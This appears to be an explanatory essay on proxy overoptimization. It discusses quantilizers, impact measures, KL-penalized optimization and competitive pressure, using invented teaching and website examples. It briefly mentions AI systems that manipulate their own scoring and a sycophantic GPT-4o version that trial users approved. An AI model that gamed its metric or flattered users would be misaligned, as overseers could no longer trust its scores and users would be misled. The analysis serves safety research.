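The loss in performance from optimizing less hard can be modest. In the earlier example of teaching plans with normally distributed errors, the best-scoring of a million plans had an average goal value of 3.44. A random plan from the top-scoring 1 percent would average about 1.9, compared with 0 for a random plan from the whole set.

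However, the quantilizer can still choose harmful actions that occur in its trusted distribution. Suppose the ministry uses the ordinary behavior of headteachers as that distribution, and one in 200 keeps weak pupils at home on test day. If this reliably puts a school in the top 1 percent, half of the quantilizer's choices will involve it. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 independent choices have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. The same number of choices from the trusted distribution would have a 1 percent chance.

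The bound also applies to good outcomes. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing one. Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and a trusted distribution is least likely to contain plans for doing those things.

Random choice works best when bad options are rare among the high scorers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero if the fraction of faulty states is small. But an omission from the proxy can affect all the high scorers. On the website, every state with a proxy value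 above 14 has a combined $C + D$ of less than 2, so picking among them at random would not help.

### Leaving everything else unchanged

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps the same proxy but must not change any attribute the proxy omits. As with their scheme for changing the proxy, this rules out overoptimization if the proxy assigns its attributes the same value as the goal does.

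On the website, $C$ and $D$ stay at 6, so the goal rises only to 19.48. The agent uses the spare capacity but can't make the good trades that would have brought the goal to 20. If the site had started with no spare capacity, this agent could only trade revenue against engagement quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that making an agent preserve a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. Researchers have tried to avoid listing the attributes by limiting how much the agent changes the world as a whole, but then they have to decide what it should leave unchanged. Suppose a school's roof is about to leak. An agent that must keep the school as it is today has to repair the roof, even if it was only asked to plan lessons. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had not existed, in which case the agent should let the roof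 leak.

The designer also has to decide how large each change is. Repainting a corridor alters more of the physical world than deleting the only copy of a pupil's coursework, but the deletion matters more. A measure of impact that reflected this would have to include much of what people value, which the designer couldn't write down in the first place. A cruder measure can still prevent very large changes, though it also blocks some useful ones.

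### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimization of a very incomplete proxy can be worthwhile, a result they call "Goldilocks' law". They start with policies that look equally good to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. The agent then optimizes a proxy, with a KL penalty for moving away from a random choice among these policies. Some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will beat the best uninformed policy, however little information about the true reward the designer can provide. The proof requires only that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ.

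An invented example shows why an intermediate level of optimization pressure can be best. Suppose half of all teaching plans change nothing and have a score and a goal value of 0. Almost all the rest improve teaching, with a score and a goal value of 1. One plan in a thousand raises the score to 2 by drilling children all day, and its goal value is $-10$. Pressure $\lambda$ multiplies each plan's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$.

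| Pressure | Average score | Average goal value | Share of harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.22 | −1.51 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.98 | −9.76 | 98% |

A little optimization pressure helps because plans with higher scores are better on average, but strong pressure favors the single plan with the highest score, regardless of that average. The best level of pressure is a little below 2. Above about 3.2, the ministry would do better to choose plans without looking at their scores.

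The theorem doesn't show how to find the right level of optimization pressure. It also establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, so a designer's own proxy may not help at any level. Where Marklund and colleagues' result on catastrophe also applies, the best level lies between no pressure and unlimited pressure, a very wide range.

### Can developers find the right level and stay there?

Developers can look for the right level by increasing the pressure in steps and asking careful judges to rate the results, but this can miss rare harms. In the teaching example, a ministry that tried 50 plans at a pressure of 2 would have about an even chance of seeing no harmful plan. With the average score still rising, it might then reasonably try a pressure of 5. Even if a harmful plan did appear, the judges would have to recognize the harm, which OpenAI's trial users did not do when they approved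 of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Tests under weak optimization may reveal different kinds of failure from those that appear under strong optimization. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional failure tends to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial failure. Learning to discount slightly inflated scores teaches a developer nothing about a system that manipulates the scoring.

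General rules for how much to optimize also depend on facts that are hard to establish. For example, the limits on safe selection that El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated apply only to some heavy-tailed errors, so a developer would first have to know how the proxy's errors are distributed.

Competition gives developers a reason to optimize past the right level even if they know where it is. None of these models includes a rival, but suppose the website in the example had one. A site that stops at the best state earns revenue of 5, while a competitor that keeps going earns up to 7.07, or 41 percent more. The competitor can use the extra money to hire better engineers or cut its advertising prices, and the first site may have to keep optimizing too or close. AI developers face a similar choice if their customers compare coding agents by test results and find out only later how hard the code is to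 maintain.

Competitive pressure to optimize hard weakens if customers notice what the metric leaves out. Users who want a more diverse feed may leave a competitor's site that optimizes too hard, and the site would then lose revenue. Harm to people who aren't customers, or harm that appears years later, doesn't weaken the pressure in this way.

If the same limit applied to every site, no site would be at a disadvantage for stopping there. For example, a regulator could cap revenue and engagement quality at 5 each, so sites would gain nothing by cutting diversity and community well-being below 5. But to choose 5 rather than 4 or 7, the regulator would need to know what diversity and community well-being are worth.
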